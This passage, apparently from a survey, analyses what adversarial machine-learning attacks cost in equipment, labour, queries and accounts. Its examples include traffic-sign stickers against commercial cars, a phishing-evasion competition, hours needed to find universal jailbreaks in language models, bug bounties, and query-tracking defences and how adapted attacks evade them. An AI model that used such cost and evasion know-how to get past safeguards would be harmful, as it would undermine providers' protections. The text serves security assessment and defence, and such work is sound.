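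Xu and colleagues' figures for satellite navigation show how much equipment prices can differ. A commercial simulator that can send false GPS signals costs $20,000 to $50,000, while researchers attacked a car's navigation with a pen-sized device that cost $223. Navigation receivers need not use machine learning, but the pricing problem is the same.

### A $3 sensor on a power cable

An extraction attack can also use equipment instead of queries. The current a GPU draws changes with the calculation it is doing, and this current creates a magnetic field around the power cable. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) describes how an attacker can place a $3 magnetic sensor near the cable to work out the structure of the network running on the GPU. The method worked on large networks, including ResNet101, a well-known image classifier.

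The $3 covers the sensor but not the instrument that records its signal, such as an oscilloscope. An attacker also needs software that infers the network's layers from the signal, and has to put the sensor next to the machine. That may be easy with a device on a desk, but a provider's data centre is locked, and getting in could cost far more than the sensor.

For this price, the attacker gets only the model's structure, meaning its layers and how they connect, without the parameters. To make a working copy, the attacker would still have to train a network with that structure, for example on answers bought from the target. The sensor could save the attacker the money spent on guessing the structure, but it does not replace the queries.

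### Labour that no parts list includes

Assembling and adjusting the equipment takes skilled work. *Light Commands* built the cheap kit partly because laboratory lasers and drivers are hard for an inexperienced person to assemble and test. Ten hours of skilled work at an assumed $50 an hour would cost $500, more than the $348 for the parts. For the $3 ultrasound kit, the same work would cost over 160 times as much as the equipment.

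Some of this work needs to be done only once for each type of target. In the *DolphinAttack* tests, the best ultrasound frequency varied from device to device, and the researchers describe measuring it as slow and labour-intensive. Once attackers know the frequency for a phone model, they can probably use it on other phones of that model. Two iPhones with identical specifications needed similar settings, although the same command had a range of 30 centimetres on one phone and 21 on the other.

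Security certifiers partly avoid the problem by scoring equipment in broad categories, along with time and expertise, and some biometric tests set a budget in advance.

### Traffic-sign attacks on commercial cars

Attacks on road signs also require a car to test them on, which is expensive. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four recent car models from leading brands for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They tested three published methods for making stickers that hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign from a car's sign-reading system.

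For each method, the researchers computed patterns on two surrogate models. One car could read only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both. This gave 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern, and they drove past each one three times. The results below use their abbreviations for the methods.

| Method | Success against other models in the original paper | Combinations that worked on commercial cars |
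|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| Average or total | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Two of the 30 combinations worked, each on all three drives, and both hid a stop sign from the same car. The other 28 failed on every drive. An attacker who chose the method with the highest published success rate in the laboratory would have failed on every car, while the method with the lowest rate fooled one of them.

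Poor reimplementation is unlikely to explain the failures. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild RP2, FTE and SIB because the original researchers had not released their code. On the models used to design the stickers, the rebuilt versions of RP2 and FTE performed about as well as the originals, and the rebuilt SIB performed better.

If a sticker costs $20, the cost per success is $39 at the average laboratory success rate of 51.6%, and $300 at a rate of 6.67%. No attacker in these tests would have paid $300, however, because a working pattern costs $20 per success against the one vulnerable car. None of the patterns worked against the other cars, or against the vulnerable car's recognition of speed-limit signs.

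The attacker therefore has to pay to find out which pattern works. Two of the six stop-sign patterns fooled the vulnerable car, so someone who tried them in random order would test 2.3 on average to find one that worked, using $47 of stickers. Renting the car would probably cost more than that. Wang and colleagues needed over two hours per car for the full set of drives, or more than $100 at $50 an hour. An attacker could spread these fixed costs over many signs, but the money is wasted if the victim drives one of the other three cars.

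With only three drives per combination, a pattern that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The evidence is stronger for speed limits, where all 54 drives failed. If every combination had the same chance of success, that chance would be at most about 5%.

Wang and colleagues think part of the explanation is that cars keep a sign in memory after it is out of view. They showed each of four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and drove on. Three of the cars still reacted when they reached the place where the sign had stood. This clearly illustrates Apruzzese and colleagues' general point that a machine-learning model is only one component of a larger system.

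For a car with such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed throughout the approach. If the car has *m* separate opportunities to recognise the sign, and the attack succeeds with probability *x* each time, then

chance of hiding a real sign = *x*^*m*

chance of showing a false sign = 1 − (1 − *x*)^*m*

If *x* is 50% and there are five opportunities, the attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time and gets a false one accepted 97% of the time. At $20 per attempt, each success costs an average of $640 for hiding a sign and about $21 for faking one. This difference may help explain why a brief phantom on a billboard can be enough, while a sticker has to work from far away right up to the sign.

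Most earlier studies averaged over video frames or stretches of road. Wang and colleagues took the same kind of average for the three methods, using the models the stickers were designed on, then estimated how often each method would hide a stop sign throughout an approach at 25 to 35 mph. The last two columns again assume $20 per attempt.

| Method | Average share of frames hidden | Estimated share of approaches hidden | Cost per success by frames | Cost per success by approaches |
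|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | $35 | $303 |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | $23 | $44 |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | $42 | $385 |

The same correction applies to the projector. In the road test by Lovisotto and colleagues, the filmed approach lasted about three seconds. If a car had one chance per second to recognise the sign, and the projection hid it 77% of the time, the attack would hide the sign all three times on about 46% of approaches.

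The commercial tests may have been harder for the attacker than ordinary driving. For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, so each approach took about 22 seconds. At 30 mph it would take less than four seconds. An attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second would succeed on 10% of approaches at 5 mph and about 66% at 30 mph.

Memory cannot explain all the failures, though. The only car that did not remember signs resisted all six stop-sign patterns, and the stickers fooled just one car, which did remember signs.

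## Human time and skill: competitions, red-team hours, bounties and scoring schemes

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They found that 27% did not mention cost, and that the 57% that tried to measure it often overlooked time and expertise. Records of contestants' query counts and submission dates in a 2021 competition show how much this can matter.

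### The 2021 phishing competition

A phishing page imitates a real website, such as a bank's, to steal passwords. In August 2021 the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition gave contestants ten phishing pages and asked them to change the code to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Each detector returned a probability that a page was phishing, and contestants earned one point for each page and detector where they got that probability below 0.1, for a maximum of 70.

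CUJO AI, the security company that supplied the detectors, describes the contest's rules in *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021). Contestants could submit as often as they liked, but ties went to the team with fewer queries. A public leaderboard showed everyone's points and query counts.

Nine contestants took part and four reached 70 points. The competition was free, but the last column shows what their queries would have cost at Google's price of $1.50 per 1,000 image labels.

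| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission | Query bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | day 31 | day 42 | $0.48 |
| 2 | 343 | day 31 | day 41 | $0.51 |
| 3 | 608 | day 5 | day 12 | $0.91 |
| 4 | 9,982 | day 17 | day 42 | $14.97 |

Ryan Reeves, who came third on the leaderboard, worked alone and finished on day 12. The winners were two data scientists from the security company Kaspersky, who finished on day 42, the last day. Their entry used 47% fewer queries than Reeves's, but two people for 42 days is seven times as much as one person for 12 days. (Apruzzese and colleagues say eight times, which does not match their own figures.)

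The order reversed because contestants could use fewer queries by thinking more. Once Reeves had a perfect score with 608 queries, others could beat him only by using fewer queries, not by being faster. By their own account, the Kaspersky team first considered training local copies of the detectors, which would have taken many queries, but dropped the plan when they saw that the leader had needed only 343. Instead, they used their experience with real phishing pages to guess what the detectors were looking for. They also noticed that the last three detectors often gave identical scores, so they tested on only one of them.

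The fourth team, by contrast, probably automated its attack and needed little human effort. Apruzzese and colleagues infer this from the thousands of queries it made, but nobody recorded the team's hours.

The leaderboard also meant the results were not independent. Apruzzese and colleagues think the top two teams would probably not have got down to 343 and 320 queries without Reeves's score to beat. The winning 320 is the number of queries experts needed when competing to use as few as possible. An attacker with no reason to limit queries might have sent thousands and finished sooner.

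Elapsed days are a poor measure of work too. The organisers logged when teams submitted pages for scoring, but not when they sent queries or how long they worked. Kaspersky's account suggests that the team had only just started when it saw the score of 343, which the runner-up reached on day 41. Seven hours later, Kaspersky submitted nine pages that fooled every detector. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt that the work began so late, because the team had made its first submission on day 31. The two winners could have spent from about 14 hours in total, if both worked through those seven hours, to 84 person-days. At the low end, they may have worked less than Reeves as well as sending fewer queries.

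Query counts are just as hard to interpret further down the leaderboard. The last-place contestant sent 110,222 queries and scored three points. The seventh-place contestant scored 36 points with 129 queries, or 3.6 per point, compared with the winners' 4.6. CUJO AI had made each detector harder to fool than the one before, so the first points were easier to earn than the last ones.

The result can also depend on what counts as a query. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that the winners of the competition's malware track needed one query for every two evasions. The same sentence gives 600 queries for 196 evasions, or about three queries per evasion. The figures agree only if sending a file to six detectors counts as one query in the first case and six in the second.

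The following year, CUJO AI stopped counting queries in its scoring. Its *MLSEC 2022* (2022) reports that contestants in the phishing track sent 78,214 requests and that the winner did not send the most.

### Adding wages to the query bill

CUJO AI tested the task before the competition, and its test is easier to price than any of the entries. Its testers knew something about how the detectors worked and reached the maximum score with about 5,000 queries and "a few days of intense effort". If that means one person for three eight-hour days at $50 an hour, the cost is

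24 × $50 + 5,000 × $0.0015 = $1,207.50

The queries account for $7.50 of this total, or 0.6%. At a wage of $10 an hour, labour would still make up 97% of the cost. For the queries to cost as much as the labour at $50 an hour, each would have to cost 24 cents, or 160 times Google's price.

The same calculation for the competition entries requires a guess at the hours worked. The next table assumes that Reeves worked two hours a day for 12 days and that the fourth team spent eight hours writing its automated attack. For Kaspersky, it gives both the 14-hour estimate and a longer one that assumes two people worked two hours a day for 42 days.

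| Entry | Assumed hours | Labour at $50 an hour | Query bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky, short estimate | 14 | $700 | $0.48 |
| Kaspersky, long estimate | 168 | $8,400 | $0.48 |
| Reeves | 24 | $1,200 | $0.91 |
| Fourth team | 8 | $400 | $14.97 |

Labour is most of the cost in every row, so the ranking depends entirely on the hours. By these guesses, the fourth team had the cheapest attack even though it sent the most queries. Kaspersky sent 288 fewer queries than Reeves, which would save 43 cents, the cost of about half a minute's work. On the long estimate, Kaspersky also spent 144 more hours than Reeves, or $25 of labour per query saved. An attacker would find that worthwhile only if each extra query carried a serious risk, such as losing an account.

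Most of this labour is a fixed cost. CUJO AI expected a trick to usually work on all of the pages or none, so an attacker can reuse one that works. Checking another page against seven detectors takes seven queries, which cost about one cent. Spread over 1,000 pages, the $1,207.50 of labour adds about $1.21 per page. Over 100,000 pages, the total falls to about 2.3 cents per page, nearly half of it for queries. This assumes that new pages need almost no work and that the detectors stay the same.

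Researchers could replace such guesses with records. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating how long an attack's code took to write, for example from the timestamps in its version history. They call the method imperfect. It would miss time spent reading and thinking, which may have been most of the work in Kaspersky's case.

Expertise can also come from earlier work that isn't counted in the cost of the attack. The winners of the 2021 malware track had also won the contest to build malware detectors, and CUJO AI says that contestants in both used knowledge of their own defences to gain a slight edge. The Kaspersky team worked on phishing detection professionally. A beginner earning half the team's hourly wage might still have cost more if they had taken ten times as long to get the same result.

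### Red-team hours

Companies and governments also report how long people spend looking for universal jailbreaks in language models. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares two leading systems released six months apart. Testers looked for a universal jailbreak that would get each system to answer forbidden questions about biology. Finding one took an expert 10 minutes on the first system and more than seven hours on the second, about 40 times as long. AISI had also found universal jailbreaks in every other system it had tested.

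At $50 an hour, the labour cost rises from about $8 to $350. Specialists like these may be paid much more, but a higher wage would not change the ratio. A bigger problem is that the two times cover different work. The expert who attacked the first system found and applied a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the work of discovering it, whereas the testers of the second system had to develop a new attack. An attacker who waited for someone else to publish that attack might also need only minutes.

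AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version, so the six-hour figure may not apply to the model the public used.

Human hours are only part of the effort in such tests. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute's red team using its own algorithm to send thousands of prompts to an unnamed system. At $1,200 per 100,000 queries, the rate calculated earlier for GPT-6.2 Astra, 5,000 prompts would cost $60. The algorithm probably cost far more to develop, and someone without it would have to build a substitute.

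The time needed to find a jailbreak also varies with the subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies put it at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other content. AISI similarly found that jailbreaks are often much harder to find in biology, which is where companies have concentrated their defences, than in other subjects. A model's general ability is a poor predictor of its resistance to attack. Across the models AISI compared, scores on difficult science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

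Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes an experiment in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get past a prototype set of filters. To win, they needed a single jailbreak that produced detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports over 1,700 hours of attacks on a later system. No attack produced answers to all eight test questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's.

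| Test | Human time | Universal jailbreak found | Labour at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, earlier system | 10 minutes | yes | $8 |
| AISI, system released six months later | over 7 hours | yes | over $350 |
| AISI, GPT-5.5 | 6 hours | yes | $300 |
| Anthropic, prototype filters | over 3,000 hours | no | over $150,000 |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | over 1,700 hours | no | over $85,000 |

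The testers behind the last two amounts found no jailbreak, so those amounts are not the price of one. The rule of three, which FAR.AI used for models it could not break, gives a rough lower bound on the price. If every hour of work had the same small chance of success, 3,000 hours without a jailbreak would imply, with 95% confidence, an average of at least 1,000 hours per jailbreak, or $50,000. For 1,700 hours, the bound is about 570 hours per jailbreak, or $28,000. The second bound is lower only because the testers stopped sooner, so it is not evidence that the later system is easier to break.

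These bounds also assume that one person's hour is equivalent to another's, which is doubtful. An AISI specialist with tested tools may achieve in an hour what would take an amateur a hundred. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, and FAR.AI's expert found working jailbreaks far more often than random search did. Total hours are hard to interpret without a description of who worked them. Ten people working 300 hours each may also find more than 3,000 people working one hour each, because they can build on what they learn, while the larger group may all try the same obvious ideas.

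Machine time can replace some of this labour. OpenAI says in its safety report for GPT-5.6 that it used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks automatically, measured in equivalents of the A100, an older data-centre chip. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $1.4 million, which would pay for 28,000 hours of human work at $50 an hour. An attacker would not need to spend that much, because they can stop after finding one weakness, while OpenAI was trying to find as many as it could.

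### What a bounty says about price

Some companies offer a reward, or bounty, to outsiders who break their safeguards. The table lists the highest rewards offered. For most programmes, the companies' terms describe only what they would pay, not what they have paid.

| Programme | Highest reward | What the jailbreak had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, prototype filters | $15,000 | answer ten questions in detail |
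| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | $25,000 | answer ten questions |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, August 2025 | $25,000 | answer ten questions |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | $25,000 | answer five questions without triggering moderation |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, July 2026 | $50,000 | pass OpenAI's biosafety challenge |

OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* gives the terms for ChatGPT agent, a model that carries out tasks online. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) give the terms for the next two models. For both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI offered $10,000 to the first team to get answers to all ten questions using several different prompts, which was $15,000 less than it offered for doing so with a single reusable prompt.

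Schechter proposed estimating the cost of breaking a system by offering a reward to whoever breaks it. This works best when anyone may take part and the company keeps raising the reward until somebody claims it. The claimed reward is then roughly an upper bound on that person's cost, because they would have stayed away if their cost were higher than the reward. The bound can be very loose. If an expert needed seven hours to win $25,000, the labour would have cost $350 at $50 an hour, about a seventieth of the reward.

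An unclaimed reward is harder to interpret, because contestants have to consider the chance that they will fail or that someone else will be first. Someone with a 10% chance of winning $25,000 can expect $2,500, which pays for 50 hours at $50 an hour. If the attack is likely to take 200 hours, they will not try, even though the work would cost only $10,000. In Anthropic's experiment, the highest reward divided by the total time worked comes to at most $5 an hour. Many of the 183 participants must have had other reasons to take part, such as curiosity or reputation, or overestimated their chances.

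The terms also limit who competes, because OpenAI selects applicants and makes them sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 programme into a permanent private one and doubled the reward to $50,000. The increase alone doesn't show whether jailbreaks had become harder to find, OpenAI wanted to attract more applicants, or it put a higher value on finding jailbreaks. The reward stayed at $25,000 until July 2026, but that doesn't mean the price of a jailbreak was constant, because OpenAI cut the number of questions from ten to five and added the condition about moderation.

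A researcher who reports a jailbreak gets paid once and then the company tries to fix it, while a criminal can keep using it or sell it to several buyers. A bounty of $50,000 might therefore be too low to attract someone with a valuable jailbreak, even if it cost very little to find. But a bounty is legal income, and some people would accept less money for that reason.

The company also decides what counts as a success. After a researcher claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that the model had not produced some of the researcher's examples and that the rest contained only general information from public sources, Kovacs reported in *SecurityWeek*.

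### Attack potential in Common Criteria

Security certifiers need to compare attacks that take different mixtures of time, skill and equipment. Common Criteria, an international system for certifying computer products, does this with a score called attack potential. The evaluator finds the easiest attack that works against a product and adds up points for five factors. The method is in the system's evaluation manual, which the standards bodies ISO and IEC also publish as ISO/IEC 18045. These are the points in the manual's 2017 edition:

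| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to one day 0; one week 1; two weeks 2; one month 4; two months 7; three months 10; four months 13; five months 15; six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
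| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke 9 |

An attack that scores below 10 points requires only "basic" attack potential. A score of 10 to 13 means "enhanced-basic", 14 to 19 "moderate" and 20 to 24 "high". A product that a basic attack can defeat gets no rating for resistance.

There is no separate factor for queries or money. Evaluators can account for queries under the window of opportunity, which covers how long the attacker needs access to the product and how many samples of it they need. Money is counted mainly through equipment, which is specialised if an attacker can buy it without much trouble and bespoke if it has to be made specially, is very expensive or is hard to obtain.

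Suppose an attacker 3D-prints a mask of an employee from photographs and wears it to try to get past an office's face-recognition lock. One evaluator might estimate two weeks of work (2 points) by a proficient person (3) with public information (0), easy access to the lock (1) and specialised equipment (4). The total is 10, so the attack needs enhanced-basic attack potential.

Another evaluator might expect the work to take a month (4) and require an expert (6). If the attacker also has to test several masks on the lock, access might count as moderate (4). With the same points for knowledge and equipment, the total is 18, which means the attack requires moderate potential. The same lock, attacked with the same mask, then appears to resist a stronger class of attacker.

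The manual defines each level to limit such differences. A proficient attacker, for instance, knows how this type of product behaves, while an expert understands the underlying algorithms and attack techniques. But evaluators still have to decide which level fits an attack, and the manual lets them choose values between two levels when a factor lies near the boundary. Their time estimates will also depend on how familiar they are with that type of attack.

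The points do not convert into dollars. Two months of work, sensitive knowledge and bespoke equipment all score 7. At $50 an hour, two months of full-time work cost about $16,000. Bespoke equipment might cost several times as much, and a bribed employee might reveal sensitive information for less. The points for time also rise unevenly. An eighth working day can add one point if it takes the attack past a limit, while the whole fourth month adds three.

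In the phishing competition, Reeves's attack would score lower on this scale than Kaspersky's. Both relied on public information and standard equipment, which add no points. Reeves finished within two weeks (2 points) and Kaspersky within two months (7). If both count as expert (6) with easy access (1), the totals are 9 and 14. A certifier looks for the easiest attack, so would rate the detectors by Reeves's 9, even though his 608 queries put him behind Kaspersky on the leaderboard.

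### Scores for cars and tests with a budget

The car industry uses almost the same points. ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, includes attack potential as one way to judge an attack's feasibility. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The manufacturer combines this rating with the possible damage to work out the risk.

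The two tables differ mainly in their time scales. The automotive scale has only five steps: up to one day (0 points), one week (1), one month (4), six months (17) and longer (19). Suppose a proficient person takes five weeks to develop a sticker that hides a road sign, using public information, easy access and standard equipment. The time scores 7 in the Common Criteria table, for a total of 11, and 17 in the automotive table, for a total of 21. On the automotive bands, 11 would mean high feasibility and 21 would mean low. If the same person finished in four weeks, the time would fall within the one-month step and the automotive total would drop to 8.

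These points are examples in an annex, and manufacturers may adapt them. That makes sense for an industry with many kinds of parts, but two companies' ratings may not be comparable as a result. Whoever estimates the time can also change the outcome a great deal by choosing five weeks instead of four.

Some biometric tests avoid part of this problem by setting limits on the attack first. The tester makes fake fingerprints or faces within those limits and measures how often they fool the system. iBeta, an American testing laboratory, allows up to eight hours and $30 for each type of fake at its first level, and two to four days and $300 at its second. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes login without passwords, sorts fakes mainly by time, skill and equipment. Its level A covers what a layman can make within a day with ordinary equipment, and level B covers what a proficient person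 can make within about a week.

The dollar limits understate the cost of these attacks because they cover only materials. At $50 an hour, eight hours of work add $400 to the $30, so labour makes up 93% of the total. At the second level, two to four eight-hour days add between $800 and $1,600 to the $300.

A fixed budget makes the results easier to compare, since every product faces roughly the same effort. The results still depend on the tester's skill, because a skilled tester can make a better mask in eight hours than a beginner can. A product that resists every $30 fake could also fail against one that costs $40. The test measures the success rate at a set budget, but an attacker usually wants to know how much they would have to spend to succeed.

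### A draft score for jailbreaks

Anthropic has proposed a draft score for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The score is the sum of points for four factors: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort and skill it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easy it is to obtain. The total determines a severity level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

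Here a high score means an easy attack, whereas in Common Criteria it means a hard one. The draft also mixes the effort an attack takes with the benefit it gives the attacker. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find scores 0 for discoverability, but it can still reach a high level if it gives experts abilities they could not get elsewhere. Skill matters both in carrying out a jailbreak and in using its results. A jailbreak may be difficult for someone who knows little about language models but produce results that even a beginner in hacking can use.

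The same jailbreak can get a different level at a later date. Anthropic gives the example of a model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw would have scored highly then. Every scanner now detects it, so the jailbreak provides no gain, and the draft's rules therefore give it level 0 whatever its other points. The effort an attack takes can similarly fall to almost nothing once the method is public, as with the 10-minute jailbreak that AISI found.

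Assessors may raise the level if they think the points understate the danger, for example because the weakness will take a long time to fix, but they cannot lower it. This prevents anyone from arguing a serious jailbreak down to a lower level after the points are awarded. But the assessors also award the points, so an assessor who overestimates the skill an attack takes will start from a level that is too low.

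## The cost of flagged queries and blocked accounts

The 2021 phishing competition counted every query equally, whether the detector caught the page or let it through. On a real platform, a pornographic picture that the filter recognises counts against the uploader's account, and a few more may get it suspended, while a holiday photograph has no consequences. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue that the total number of queries is therefore an incomplete measure of an attack's cost.

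### A separate price for each flag

They write the cost as a weighted sum:

cost = all queries × base price + flagged queries × extra price per flag

Every query has a base price, which covers fees and bandwidth. A flagged query also has an extra price, which covers the platform's response, such as slowing the account down or closing it. The weight of a flag is the extra price divided by the base price.

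Most attacks search along the border between what the filter flags and what it passes, so the filter flags many of their queries. Debenedetti and colleagues ran five published label-only attacks on an ImageNet classifier and counted a query as flagged if the classifier gave it the label the attacker wanted to escape. Between 50% and 84% of the queries were flagged.

"Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs" lowers the share of flagged queries by changing how attacks search for the border between allowed and flagged inputs. Suppose an attack can blend a forbidden picture with a harmless one in 1,000 proportions and needs to find the point where the filter starts to flag the blend. Halving the range each time takes about ten queries, half of them flagged. Starting from the harmless end and moving one step at a time can take 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. Moving about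 32 steps at a time and then switching to single steps takes at most about 63 queries, with two flagged. The title refers to a puzzle with the same solution, which is to find the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking, using only a few eggs.

The next table applies the formula to three attacks, using approximate counts calculated from the published ratios. Costs are in multiples of the base price. RayS works under a different limit on image changes, so its rows can't be compared with the others.

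| Attack | Flags per search | All queries | Flagged | Cost at weight 10 | At weight 1,000 | At weight 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | original | 1,752 | 953 | 11,000 | 955,000 | 9.5 million |
| HopSkipJump | one | 1.13 million | 611 | 1.14 million | 1.75 million | 7.2 million |
| OPT | original | 9,731 | 4,975 | 59,000 | 5.0 million | 49.8 million |
| OPT | two | 23,200 | 1,216 | 35,000 | 1.24 million | 12.2 million |
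| OPT | one | 1.67 million | 686 | 1.68 million | 2.36 million | 8.5 million |
| RayS | original | 328 | 244 | 2,800 | 244,000 | 2.4 million |
| RayS | two | 215 | 138 | 1,600 | 138,000 | 1.4 million |
| RayS | one | 390 | 103 | 1,400 | 103,000 | 1.0 million |

The redesign of RayS saves money at all three weights. For HopSkipJump, cutting the flags by about a third takes roughly 650 times as many queries, which saves money only if the weight is above about 3,300. At Google's price for image labels, the extra queries would cost about $1,700 and avoid 342 flags, or about $5 per flag avoided. Debenedetti and colleagues themselves doubt that such attacks are worth their cost against real systems.

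### When fewer queries cost more

Debenedetti and colleagues also tried RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images. The original version needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, and the redesigned version 311, of which 79 were flagged. At $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the original costs $0.34 and the redesigned version $0.47. Now suppose that each flag adds five cents:

original: 225 × $0.0015 + 172 × $0.05 = $8.94

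redesigned: 311 × $0.0015 + 79 × $0.05 = $4.42

The attack with fewer queries costs twice as much. The order reverses as soon as a flag adds more than about 0.14 cents.

The detector charged the same for every query and imposed no penalties, so the original attack was cheaper on that service. Both counts were taken when half of the 200 test pictures had a small enough change. An attacker who stopped at that point would pay up to twice as much per success.

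However, a fixed price per flag may be too simple. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on evasion, points out that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender, who may respond with rate limits, block lists or human review. The first 50 flags might then cost the attacker almost nothing, and the next one might end the attack.

Unflagged queries can also increase the number of accounts an attack needs. In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) consider an attack on X that sends a million unflagged pictures for every 100 flagged ones. If X suspends an account after ten violations, the 100 flags use up ten accounts. But X also limits each account to 2,400 posts a day, so an attacker who opens a new account whenever one reaches the limit needs about 400. With only ten accounts, the attack would take about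 six weeks.

Salmani and colleagues built attacks that take the weight as a setting. With a weight of 1, their search halves the range, and with a very high weight it moves one step at a time. They gave each attack the same total budget and measured how much it had to change the picture. On one model, their version of HopSkipJump needed a 5% smaller change than the original at a weight of 2 and a 48% smaller change at a weight of 1,000. An attacker who guesses the weight wrongly could therefore lose much of the benefit.

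### Defences that compare queries

A filter flags a query for its content. Some defences also look for queries that resemble earlier ones, since an attacker usually sends many versions of one picture. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) introduced this approach for evasion attacks in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. Their system stores a short numerical summary of every picture an account sends. If a new picture is too close, on average, to its 50 nearest matches, the provider closes the account. The paper measures an attack by the number of accounts it uses.

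An unmodified attack took 14,720 queries and 288 accounts to produce one altered picture. The best attack the researchers designed against their own defence took 13,400 queries and 97 accounts and succeeded 76% of the time. Another needed only 82 accounts but succeeded 14% of the time. If failures used up as many accounts as successes, the attack with the 76% success rate would need about 128 accounts per success, and the one with the 14% rate would need almost 600.

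Chen and colleagues also estimated the costs for an attacker who uses a single account and is assumed to know in advance which queries would reveal the attack. Avoiding detection would raise the cost of attacking one picture from about $20 to about $1,500 if the provider stores each customer's last 10,000 queries. If the provider instead stores 100 hours of queries, the attack would take more than a year. Storage would cost the provider at most 14 cents a month per customer.

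These estimates depend on accounts being hard to replace. *Blacklight* (2020) describes a defence designed for attackers who have many accounts. The defence compares each query with those from all customers and rejects close matches instead of relying on bans, so buying more accounts doesn't help the attacker.

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) tested four query-tracking defences, including these two. Standard attacks mostly failed, but attacks adapted to the defences usually succeeded. In a typical case, an attack on small photographs took about 900 queries without a defence and 1,540 with *Blacklight*. At $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the defence added less than a dollar to the cost of the attack. The largest increase was about $18, for an attacker who saw only labels and wanted an ImageNet classifier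 to give a particular wrong label. Feng and colleagues calculate that a standard attack with a budget of 100,000 queries would cost over $100 and typically fail.

The $18 increase covers only attacks that succeeded. The attack behind that figure succeeded against *Blacklight* on half of the pictures. Its successes took 27,620 queries on average, which cost $41 at $1.50 per 1,000. If each failure used the full 100,000 queries, the cost per success would be about $191, including failures. The $100 for a standard attack is the budget rather than the amount spent, because those attacks stopped at the first rejection in the tests. An attacker who noticed the rejections could also stop early.

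Preparation also adds a small cost. Feng and colleagues needed up to 15 minutes and about 1,000 queries to choose settings for a new collection of pictures. At $50 an hour, the labour costs up to $12.50, and the queries cost at most $1.50. For a single picture, this preparation would usually cost more than the defence adds to the cost of the attack.

A newer defence, from Lee, Fang and Chang's *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), may change these prices. It first looks for similar queries and then checks whether the model's confidence values follow the pattern of a search. They report that it detected every attack sequence in their tests, raised false alarms on at most 6% of ordinary sequences, and withstood the method of Feng and colleagues.

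Even a 6% false-alarm rate is high for a provider that wants to close accounts automatically. If one customer in 1,000 is an attacker, that rate would produce about 60 false alarms for each real one. When Feng and colleagues made *Blacklight* stricter, false alarms rose from 0.2% to 0.9% of ordinary pictures, and every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. If a provider has to tolerate some suspicious queries before closing an account, each flag costs the attacker less.

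### What a replacement account costs

Adding accounts to the basic sum gives

cost = fixed cost + queries × price per query + accounts × price per account

An account lasts until it reaches its limit on flags or queries. Debenedetti and colleagues assume that an attacker needs a new account after seven flags, when Facebook stops a user from posting for a day. Their original attack on the commercial detector would then take 25 accounts, and the redesigned one 12. Facebook's 30-day restriction comes after ten violations, so an attacker willing to wait a day would need about 18 accounts for the original attack and 8 for the redesigned one.

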